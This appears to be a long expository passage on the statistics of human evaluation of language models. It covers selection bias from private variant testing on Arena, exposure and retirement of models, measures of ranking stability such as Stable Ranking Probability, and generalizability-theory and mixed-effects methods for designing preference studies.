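
One thousand votes give a standard error of roughly 10 points. The effect grows by only about seven points when the number of variants goes from 10 to 50. Collecting four times as many votes on each variant halves the effect.

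### How large the advantage was

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with the copies being equally good. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 15 points for the difference, so two identical models would differ by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best of several scores benefits from that noise.

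The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the two versions were equally good, a 38-point difference would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the higher-scoring version was probably better at winning Arena votes. A company that released that version would gain partly from luck and partly from a real difference.

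The largest claimed gains came from a simulation and are unreliable. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants should raise the best score. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, points out that the result depends entirely on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. It also objects that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with measurement error.

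Arena ran its own simulation and found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives an advantage of about 12 points for the best of 50 equally strong variants, assuming that about a third of those votes are ties and the standard error is therefore about 5 points.

An 11-point difference corresponds to a win rate of only 51.6%, so a user would hardly notice it. But it could change a model's rank by about four places within Arena's closely spaced top ten.

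When variants differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score also brings a real gain. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation. The highest measured score will then be about 22 points above the average variant, and on average half of that lead is real and half is luck. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable for the real half, but a company that could test only one variant would miss that half too, and the variant that Arena's visitors prefer may not be the best one for other users.

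Arena also replied that new votes quickly remove the selection effect. How quickly depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. If it does, a model that enters with 3,000 votes and an 11-point advantage would keep 60% of that advantage, or nearly 7 points, after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 point after 27,000. If the site counted only votes cast after the choice of variant, the advantage would disappear at once, though the score would be less precise at first.

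The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Use could still have been very unequal, because a small laboratory may not know that it can test many variants, and may have only one to submit.

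### How often visitors see each model

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues measured the share of a day's comparisons that included a given model, and recorded each company's highest figure. It was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small AI company. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

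If the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one score, fits the votes, showing some models more often than others mainly affects the precision of their scores. It does not by itself favour the models shown most. A model with ten times as many comparisons as another has a confidence interval about one third as wide. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, the choice of pairs can change the ranking, and Arena reweights votes to correct for this.

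Exposure also determines how much a company learns about visitors' prompts. Companies that run their own model for Arena receive every prompt the site sends to it, while others could request only 20% of the data from their models' comparisons. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Such data can help a company prepare for future votes because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

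They argue that companies can use these prompts to fit their models to Arena. Their main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the live site. That objection is fair, but the experiment does show that the data helps with Arena-like prompts. The benefit didn't extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the model's score fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%.

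The dispute about open models is largely about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues report that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and that models whose weights anyone can download but whose licences or training data are less open received another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure and slightly less than the 39.6% that Google and OpenAI received between them.

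### When models leave the site

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. A site that adds new models must retire old ones, and the difference is modest, but it matters to open developers, who lose both exposure and data when a model disappears.

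Retiring a model can distort the ranking if visitors' prompts change afterwards. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D on 90% of prompts of one type but only 20% of another. If the two meet equally often on both types, B wins 55% of the time and leads by 35 points. But if D retires before visitors start asking the second type of question, B's recorded win rate against D is 90%, which implies a lead of 382 points. In the full simulation, retiring D halfway through also changed the order of the other three models.

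Arena's prompts have changed, though less abruptly. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The simulation shows that retiring models can cause errors, but it doesn't measure their size on Arena. The researchers also warn that retiring too many models could split the rest into groups with no comparisons between them, leaving their relative scores undefined. They demonstrate this in a simulation too, but don't show that it has happened on Arena.

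In a more drastic test with real votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from each dataset, along with all its votes. In the Chatbot Arena data, this removed 6.2% of the votes, changed the positions of 28 models, one of them by ten places, and caused five changes of membership in the top ten. In MT-Bench, the same test removed 30.3% of the votes but left the ranking unchanged. Retiring a model from Arena differs from this test because the model's old votes can still influence the scores of models it once faced.

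### What Arena changed afterwards

Arena adopted some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations and rejected others. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* announced that from 15 June 2025 the site would publicly list retired models, and stated that all companies could test several variants. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's policy as of October 2026, given in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

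| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | The company receives the results privately and can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
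| List all retired models | A public list |

In its reply to the paper, Arena had also promised that if a company tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. Arena now marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary, whatever the number of variants, but it replaces the 2,000-vote threshold with "enough" new votes.

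Other rules address the problem with Llama 4. A company that wants a score published before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. The rules on sampling have become less specific. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gave new and leading models as examples of models that Arena might show more often. The later text mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", so it is unclear whether the practice changed.

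Companies still don't have to disclose how many variants they tested. Two models can therefore have the same score and confidence interval even if one was the only version its maker tested and the other was the best of 27. If all 27 were equally good and their scores had a standard error of 5 points when the company chose, the chosen model's score would start about 10 points too high, and the confidence interval would not account for this bias.

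## Testing a protocol by repeating it

Nobody knows the true ranking of language models, so researchers can't check a human ranking against it, but they can repeat the study and see whether they get the same ranking. If a protocol ranks model A clearly ahead of model B in one study and behind it in the next, and only the sample of people or prompts has changed, at least one result is misleading. Repeating a study in this way is one form of meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation method. A protocol that tends to give the same ranking each time is stable.

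The most direct way to test a protocol is to repeat a whole study. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the fifth round of a yearly project that tests whether evaluations in natural language processing can be reproduced. Human evaluations have a poor record, according to earlier work cited in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). But repeating a study once gives only one comparison, and it takes many to measure how often a protocol leads to the same conclusions. A cheaper method is to collect one very large set of judgments, draw many small studies from it and compare their results.

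### Stable Ranking Probability

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used such simulated repeats at Google to compare ways of organizing human evaluation. For their measure, they take a set of studies that all follow one protocol and check, for every ordered pair, whether the second study confirms the first. It does if every statistically significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there.

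Stable Ranking Probability = ordered pairs in which the second study confirms the first / all ordered pairs

Suppose three studies compare systems A, B and C.

| Study | Order | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A beats C, B beats C |
| 2 | B, A, C | A beats C, B beats C |
| 3 | A, C, B | A beats B |

Studies 1 and 2 confirm each other. They order A and B differently, but neither finds that difference significant. Study 1 confirms study 3, whose only significant finding is that A beats B. Study 3 puts C ahead of B, so it doesn't confirm study 1. Neither study 2 nor study 3 confirms the other. Three of the six ordered pairs of studies pass, so the Stable Ranking Probability is 0.5.

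The measure is strict because a pair of studies fails if even one significant difference reverses. If a study finds ten independent significant differences and each has a 98% chance of keeping its direction in the second study, all ten do so only 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because many of their systems were so far apart that almost every study ordered them correctly, which kept Kendall's tau within a narrow range whatever the protocol. They tried about a dozen measures, and all led to the same recommendations. A version that also required significance in the second study was too strict to be useful because its values were near zero.

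A high Stable Ranking Probability can also mean that a study found few or no significant differences. A study that found none is always confirmed, because a repeat has nothing to contradict. If two systems are equally good, about 5% of studies will find a significant difference by chance, and half of the repeats of those studies will reverse it. The Stable Ranking Probability is then 0.975. With ten separate pairs of equally good systems, it would fall to 0.78 under the same protocol. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare protocols only on the same systems, and they should report the number of significant differences beside it.

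### Simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings

Riley and colleagues worked with machine translation, where professional evaluators often use a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An evaluator reads one translation at a time, marks each error, and labels its type and severity (major or minor). A formula turns the errors into a score, and the system with the lowest average score ranks first.

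The data cover 181 documents, with translations into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Seven professional translators rated the German translations and six rated the Chinese ones, and three of them rated each translation. They produced 138,618 ratings of segments, usually single sentences.

To simulate a study, the researchers chose some of the documents and assigned each translation to one of the three people who had rated it, following the rules of the protocol they were testing. They used only that person's ratings to calculate the ranking and the significant differences. They did this 250 times for most protocols and study sizes, with 50 simulations on each set of documents, and compared only studies that used the same documents. In most of the experiments, then, Stable Ranking Probability shows whether other evaluators would reach the same conclusions about the same texts,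 but doesn't include the variation that new texts would add.

Simulated repeats are more alike than real ones would be. When each item has three ratings to draw from, two simulated studies of the same documents draw the same individual rating for about a third of their items. A real repeat with new evaluators would reuse no ratings, so it would probably confirm the first study less often. The simulation is therefore better for comparing the stability of two protocols than for predicting how often either would succeed.

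### What made the rankings more stable

| Change to the protocol | Effect for English–German | Effect for English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One person rates all systems' translations of a text | Stability roughly doubles | Large gain |
| Everyone rates an equal share | Gain | Loss |
| Each person's scores are put on a common scale | Small gain in large studies, bigger in small ones | Modest gain |
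| One rating each on twice as many texts, instead of two ratings each | Gain | Gain |

Giving one person all the translations of a text helped most, because evaluators differ in harshness. Suppose a harsh evaluator gives 2 penalty points where a lenient one gives 1. If the harsh evaluator rates 60% of system A's translations and 40% of system B's, A averages 1.6 and B 1.4, although they are equally good. Six of the 15 English–German systems had average scores between 0.98 and 1.18, so an error of 0.2 could reorder them all. When the same person rates both systems' translations of each text, harshness raises both averages equally.

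Under a weaker rule, each person gets one translation from every system, but the texts can differ. This removes the effect of some evaluators being harsher overall, but not the effect of an evaluator being strict only about, say, legal texts. The results were much more stable than with no rule, but usually less stable than when the same person got every system's translation of a text.

Giving evaluators equal shares of the work made the German rankings more stable but the Chinese rankings less stable. Riley and colleagues attribute this to an unusual pattern of agreement among the Chinese evaluators, who agreed more than the German evaluators about the systems overall (Kendall's tau of 0.85 against 0.69) but less about individual documents (0.29 against 0.40). If one person rates a large batch, these document-level disagreements average out, so any of the Chinese evaluators reaches about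 the same ranking.

The simulation itself may explain part of the Chinese result. In the most uneven studies, one person rated each half of the documents. Three people were available for each half, which allows only nine assignments, so about one pair of studies in nine was identical and passed automatically. The researchers still recommend equal shares, along with training and clear guidelines to reduce differences between evaluators, although their data support equal shares in one language and contradict that advice in the other. Equal shares also prevent any single person's taste from dominating the result.

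The researchers put scores on a common scale by subtracting each evaluator's average and dividing by that evaluator's standard deviation. This helped most in studies that broke the other rules. In Chinese, it could make ungrouped studies as stable as grouped ones. Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly, because a well-designed study gains little from it.

### More items or more ratings of each

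Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. They drew new documents for every study to keep the comparison fair, because two double-rated studies of the same documents would have shared more ratings than two single-rated ones. A second rating of the same document reduces the influence of one evaluator, but a rating of a new document also shows how the systems handle different material.

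Collecting more ratings of fewer items worked better in other simulations. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, modelled datasets about toxic and offensive posts. They simulated human ratings, a model A that follows the same pattern as the humans and a model B with added errors, then measured how often A scored significantly better than B. Five to ten responses per item were too few for many measures. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting up to 100 per item could be better than covering more items. Pandita and colleagues extended the method to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and usually needed the fewest ratings in total when each item had more than ten.

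These results are consistent with the translation study because the two measured different things. Korn and Welty (*Building better AI benchmarks*, 2026) explain that more items help in matching the majority's answer, while more ratings per item help in capturing the range of opinion. If 60% of people call a post toxic, a single rating can't show that the other 40% disagree. The simulations also gave the models as many responses per item as the humans, so some of the benefit of more ratings may come from sampling the models more often.

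A win rate is an average over votes, so it is closer to Riley and colleagues' problem. Researchers who only want to rank models should usually collect votes on new prompts. If they also want to know whether people disagree, they need several votes on at least some items, and the right number depends on the budget.

### From marking errors to choosing between chatbots

In a pairwise comparison, one person sees both answers, so someone who is harsh about everything will be equally harsh to both. But tastes can still affect the ranking when different people judge different pairs. Suppose someone who likes short answers compares A with B, and someone who likes long ones compares B with C. The two verdicts reflect different standards, so combining them gives little evidence about how A compares with C.

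Following the recommendation fully would mean giving one person every model's answer to a prompt. This is practical for six short answers but much harder for long reports, since the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three. A voting site can't show one person every answer if each visitor judges only one pair.

The advice on workload also applies here as a precaution. A few enthusiasts who cast many of the votes can make a ranking stable while they keep voting, because it partly reflects their preferences. Putting scores on a common scale has no direct equivalent when people only name a winner, but votes that include "slightly better" and "much better" could be adjusted this way. Evaluators who call ties at very different rates cause a similar problem.

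Nobody has shown that the effects are the same size in chatbot comparisons. The translators were trained professionals who do this work regularly, and translations can be checked against a source text. Riley and colleagues warn that their recommendations may be less suitable for untrained evaluators or very different tasks. Chatbot prompts vary far more than news documents, which might favor using more prompts. But visitors' votes may also be noisier, which would favor collecting more votes per item.

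### One translation at a time, or two side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three ways for professional translators to judge machine translations. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or only chose between the two on a five-point scale that ran from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The researchers chose five pairs of systems for Chinese–English and five for English–German, with the systems in each pair close in quality.

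They evaluated the formats on five measures: agreement between people, consistency in marking an error that both translations share, rankings of single segments, rankings of systems, and the kinds of errors found. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two people.

| Result | Single, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
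|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked alike, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Significant differences, out of 10 system pairs | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

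Much of the gain in consistency is to be expected, because a person who sees both translations can mark an error in one and then mark it in the other. But consistency also rose for systems that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Comparison also raised the share of Chinese–English errors that concerned accuracy from 28% to 43%, partly because people noticed mistakes they had missed before and partly because they relabelled others.

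Simply choosing a winner, which is closest to how people judge chatbots, barely raised agreement above that of the single format. Any two of the three formats gave the same result on only 54% to 65% of segments, depending on the formats and the language. Yet all three ranked nine of the ten system pairs in the same order.

In the exception, both kinds of error marking put one German system, Online-A, significantly ahead of Online-Y, while direct choice put Online-Y ahead, but not significantly. Under Riley and colleagues' rule, direct choice would therefore fail to confirm error marking. But error marking would confirm direct choice, because all eight significant differences found by direct choice go in the same direction in the other two formats.

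Song and colleagues conclude that direct choice is efficient but may miss subtle differences, because evaluators called so many ties. The system results don't clearly support the concern about subtle differences, since direct choice found more significant differences than either form of error marking. The sample is small, particularly for Chinese–English, where removing one unusual annotator left 220 of 377 segments. The single-translation ratings came from an earlier project, a year before the others, so the formats also differ in timing.

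The experiment mostly compares formats and doesn't show how stable each one is, but it does include one small repeat. GPT-4's German translations appeared in two different pairs, and side-by-side error marking gave them nearly the same score both times, −0.29 and −0.31.

### Drawing new samples of evaluators

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, define a protocol's stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking of systems from all the evaluators and the rankings from many random subsets of them. A value of 1 means that the choice of subset never changes the order.

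As in *Ideation Arena*, the subset's votes also count towards the full ranking, which raises the correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a similar test on ways of evaluating automatic translation metrics. It draws between 100 and 1,000 inputs, compares the resulting ranking with the full one, and repeats this 1,000 times for each sample size. In such tests, the measured agreement must approach 1 as the sample approaches the full set, so high agreement from a large sample is weak evidence that a new study would agree.

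Bonagiri and colleagues used their definition to test a new way of counting judgments. The usual method takes the majority label for each answer. Theirs estimates how strict and how accurate each evaluator is, then gives each answer partial credit according to how likely it is to be good. For MT-Bench, they report that the standard deviation of a model's rank across subsets, averaged over the six models, was 0.259 with majority votes and 0.197 with the new method. It would be 0.20 if two pairs of neighbouring models each swapped places in a tenth of the subsets, so the improvement amounts to somewhat fewer swaps between neighbours.

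The MT-Bench result is also hard to interpret because the method needs a label for each answer, but the evaluators compared answers in pairs. Bonagiri and colleagues labelled a winning answer "correct", a losing one "incorrect" and a tied one "partial", which turned 3,355 votes into 6,710 labels. If an answer beat LLaMA-13B and lost to GPT-4, its labels conflict as though evaluators had disagreed about it, even if everyone would have agreed on both comparisons. Similarly, an evaluator who happened to see an answer next to strong rivals will seem strict. The new method may therefore be correcting partly for differences between opponents as well as differences between evaluators.

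With little data, the method made rankings less stable. On a set of medical summaries with two evaluators and 78 labels, the average variation in rank rose from 0.503 to 0.587. Two other datasets included only two systems each, and every method ranked them the same way each time. Modelling the evaluators seems worthwhile only when they disagree often and each has judged enough items to reveal their habits.

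### How easy pairs hide an unreliable method

Suppose 20 models form ten pairs of near-equals, with large gaps between the pairs. A protocol that orders models correctly across the large gaps but randomly within each close pair will have an average Kendall's tau of 0.95 with the true ranking, because only 10 of the 190 possible pairs are close. It will look almost as good as a perfect protocol, but it can't show whether a new version of a model is slightly better than the last, which is what a developer is likely to want to know.

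In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found this problem in the tests researchers use to justify LLM judges and other automatic evaluations. They compared eight such evaluations with Arena's ranking, first on all pairs of models and then only on pairs with close scores on the automatic evaluation.

| Evaluation | Kendall's tau, all pairs | Pairs within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
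|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.869 means that the evaluation and Arena rank about 93% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.196 means about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Recent papers reported improvements of roughly two points on these tests, so many of those gains may be weak evidence of whether people would prefer the new model.

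Part of the drop has causes other than the judges. Arena's scores are also uncertain, and when two models are nearly equal, even a perfect judge would often disagree with a ranking based on a finite number of votes. Choosing pairs with close judge scores also selects the cases in which the judge detected little difference.

*The Progress Illusion* used only human votes to test how much a ranking depends on the reference model. For each of ten reference models, the researchers took the comparisons involving that model from a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes and ranked the other models by their win rates against it. Kendall's tau between these rankings and the official one ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. The rankings differ partly because a very strong reference model beats all weak models almost every time, so its win rates don't show which weak models are better. Another reason is probably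 a lack of data, since each reference model had only about 3,400 to 7,400 comparisons, spread over dozens of opponents.

The same check would improve tests of human protocols. If a study repeats its protocol and reports a tau of 0.95 between the two rankings, readers also need to know how often neighbouring models kept their order. The researchers can recalculate tau for close pairs only, as *The Progress Illusion* recommends for LLM judges. They can choose those pairs using separate data, so that noise in the test doesn't determine which pairs count as close.

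### A ranking can be stable and wrong

Two stable methods can give different rankings because they measure different things. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared nine ways of measuring how persuasive language models are, on the same 15 models. Eight were reliable, with a split-half reliability between 0.82 and 0.99, yet they disagreed about which models were most persuasive. Noise limits how closely two methods can agree:

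highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Two methods with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.99 can have a correlation of at most 0.90. When the correlation is far below its limit, more data won't make the methods agree. The methods relied largely on LLM judges, but the same reasoning applies to human protocols. If raters choose the more helpful answer under one protocol and the more accurate answer under another, each protocol could reproduce its own ranking every time without the two rankings ever matching.

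A change that makes a ranking more stable can also move it further from the truth, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if one person judges everything, repeating the study with that person will produce the same ranking as long as their taste stays the same. Statistical models of evaluators don't solve this problem. The method in *STABLEVAL* assumes that people's errors are independent once the true quality of an answer is known, and Bonagiri and colleagues warn that shared biases break this assumption. If most evaluators favour longer answers, the method will treat the few who don't as unreliable.

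In the earlier example, one group of evaluators judged by quality and the other by length. The better model, A, won 56% of comparisons in the first group and 34% in the second. If each study has 100 independent comparisons, two studies by the first group will name the same winner about 80% of the time, because a 56% win rate is close enough to 50% for chance to reverse the result. Two studies by the second group will name the same winner more than 99.9% of the time, and that winner will be B, the worse model. A researcher who chose between these protocols by stability alone would pick the one that judges by length.

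## Planning a study that separates the sources of disagreement

A vote for model A may mean that A wrote the better answer to that prompt, that the evaluator usually likes A's style, or that the evaluator wasn't paying attention. A single study can estimate how much each contributes if several people judge each prompt and each person judges several prompts. This method, called generalizability theory, comes from educational testing. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, trace it to a 1963 article by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser.

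*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) illustrates how to separate the sources of disagreement with a writing test in which raters grade students' essays on several topics. The students correspond to language models, the topics to prompts and the raters to evaluators. Differences in the students' ability account for 0.25 of variance in the grades. Another 0.15 comes from different students doing better on different topics, 0.04 comes from raters favouring particular students, and 0.12 is left over. Differences in topic difficulty and rater harshness add a little more, but they don't affect the students' order if the same raters grade everyone on the same topics.

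Averaging over more topics or raters shrinks the parts that cause errors:

error variance = 0.15 / topics + 0.04 / raters + 0.12 / (topics × raters)

With three topics and two raters, the error variance is 0.09. Doubling the raters lowers it to 0.07, while doubling the topics lowers it to 0.055 with the same number of grades. Researchers can therefore run a small first study to estimate the variance components, then use those estimates to choose how many topics and raters a larger study should have for a given number of grades.

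### A thousand votes between two models

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 votes on models A and B, without ties. A's win rate varies across evaluators with a standard deviation of 0.10 and across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.20. The leftover variance, 0.20, includes momentary errors and individual tastes that apply only to certain prompts. The parts add up to 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.20 = 0.25, the variance of a single vote in an even contest. The variance of A's measured win rate is then

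0.01 / evaluators + 0.04 / prompts + 0.20 / votes

and its square root is the standard error.

| Design with 1,000 votes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 evaluators all judge the same 100 prompts | 4.0 points |
| 10 evaluators share 1,000 prompts | 3.5 points |
| 100 evaluators share 100 prompts, with ten votes on each | 2.6 points |
| 100 evaluators share 1,000 prompts | 1.8 points |

The usual formula for independent votes gives 1.6 points for all four designs. If the models were equally good, a researcher who used that figure would announce a significant winner about 44% of the time in the first design and about 9% of the time in the last, instead of 5%.

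If the same ten people judged an unlimited number of prompts, the standard error would still be above 3.2 points, because ten people are a small sample of the possible evaluators.

A researcher may care only about these ten people, for example because they set a company's editorial standard. Their tastes are then part of what the study is meant to measure, and the standard error in the first design falls to 2.4 points. Brennan calls this fixing a facet. The result is more precise because it no longer covers what other evaluators would prefer.

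Some design choices affect every vote in the same way, so a larger sample doesn't average out their effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about LLM evaluations, where the scoring method is one such choice. In a human study, the question wording and the tie rule are other examples. Researchers have to vary these choices deliberately to learn how much they affect the results.

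### When differences between evaluators change the conclusion

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much shared readers and stories can widen the uncertainty in a result. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. Twenty of the pairs compared GPT-5, which set its own reasoning length, with GPT-4o. GPT-5 won 60% of the 140 votes. If the votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68%, which would clearly favor GPT-5. The paper's interval, which accounts for the shared readers and stories, runs from 43.4% to 77.5% and so includes an even split.

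They also drew new samples of the story pairs at random, and GPT-5 came out ahead in at least 99.9% of them. But every sample used the same seven readers, so that figure doesn't account for differences between readers. Across all 60 pairs, one reader preferred the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 36.7% of the time, so a different group of seven could easily have produced a different result.

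The typical variation between readers in this study corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points in an even contest, somewhat more than the 10 points in the example above. This estimate is rough because it comes from only seven people, and tastes in fiction may differ more than opinions about a coding answer.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the same problem in safety labels. They simulated a model that matched human labels and a worse one with 30% of its labels changed at random, then tested whether the first was significantly more accurate. In one dataset, 123 people had labelled the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 labels, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew people separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when it kept the same people throughout. In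 another dataset, people had labelled comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. People who judge many items create the same dependence in pairwise comparisons as in these labels.

### Mixed-effects analysis

Researchers usually account for this dependence with a mixed-effects model. For two language models, a simple version is

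log odds that A wins = overall preference + evaluator's leaning + prompt's leaning

Someone who has voted for A three times out of three may simply have had three prompts that suited A, so the program doesn't treat each person's record as an exact measure of their leaning. It models the leanings as a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width. The interval around the overall preference is wider when the curve is wider or when there are fewer people. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes how such models estimate the variances used in generalizability theory.

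Researchers can add terms for factors they want to compare directly, such as two evaluator pools or the position of an answer. *PLURAL* (2026), which tests a model trained to reflect values from different countries, analyzes country in two ways. One analysis treats India, Brazil and Japan as a sample of countries and estimates that people prefer the adapted model to the unadapted one 66% of the time. The other estimates each country separately and gives 72% for India, 71% for Japan and 58% for Brazil, where the preference is not significant. Three countries are too few to show how much preferences vary around the world, so the separate figures are easier to interpret.

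A mixed-effects model can't make up for a poor design. If each evaluator judges only one item, the model can't distinguish their general leaning from their reaction to that item.

### A design that measures several problems at once

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models and find out why people disagree about them. The researcher chooses 500 prompts and recruits 50 crowdworkers and 50 experts. Two people from each pool judge each prompt, which gives 2,000 votes, or 20 per person. Each person later repeats two of these judgments and also judges two prompts for which the better answer is known.

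| Part of the design | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both pools judge the same prompts | Whether crowdworkers and experts prefer different models | 1,000 extra votes and experts' higher pay |
| Two people per pool judge each item | How much people within a pool disagree | Fewer prompts for the same number of votes |
| Each person repeats a tenth of their items two weeks later | How often one person changes their mind | 200 votes and the effort of bringing people back |
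| Half the evaluators of each item see the answers in reverse order | Whether people favour the left or right answer | Almost nothing |
| Each person judges two items with a known better answer | Whether people miss errors that matter | 200 votes and the work of preparing the items |
| The researcher fixes the tie rule in advance | Nothing, but it prevents choosing the rule that gives the preferred result | Nothing |

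At five minutes per comparison, the 2,400 votes take 200 hours, including about 17 hours each for the repeated items and the known-answer items.

With the variances from the earlier example, each pool's win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. Using 1,000 prompts with one vote per pool would lower it only to 2.1, so collecting a second vote reduces precision only slightly. The second vote lets the researcher check whether two people from the same pool agree more often than a crowdworker and an expert do.

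The design can detect only large differences between the pools' win rates. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 8 points. The shifts that Jha measured between crowdworkers and experts were typically about 2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same reliability would take roughly 16 times as many people and votes.

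The repeated items help split the leftover variance into people's own inconsistency and lasting differences in how they react to particular prompts. For votes without ties, the variance from inconsistency is half the rate at which people change their verdicts. If people repeat 68% of their choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, inconsistency would account for 0.32 / 2 = 0.16 of the leftover 0.20, and lasting differences for the other 0.04. This split is rough because, with 200 repeats, the measured 68% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way.

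One of each person's two repeats should keep the original order of the answers, and the other should reverse it. If all repeats kept the same order, someone who always chose the left answer would look perfectly consistent. The main votes are a more sensitive test for this habit. Since each model appears on the left half the time, evaluators without a position bias should choose the left answer in about half of all comparisons. With 2,000 votes, a bias of about 3 percentage points would usually be detectable.

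Only the known-answer items in this design test whether people choose the better answer, not just whether they agree. The researcher could pair a correct answer with a longer, more confident version that has a serious factual error inserted. If most people choose the flawed version, they may share a bias that no measure of agreement would reveal. The result applies only to the kind of error the researcher inserted.

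Some studies use such items to exclude people. *DARC* (2026) devotes about 10% of items to quality checks, split between known-answer items and attention checks. It excludes anyone who fails more than two attention checks or strays too far from the expected judgment on more than 20% of the known-answer items. A rule like this needs enough checks per person. With ten two-choice items, someone who guesses has a 5% chance of passing, and a careful person who errs 10% of the time has a 7% chance of being excluded. With only two items per person, as in the design above, a guesser gets both right a quarter of the time, so those items can be used to estimate a pool's error rate but shouldn't be used to exclude individuals.

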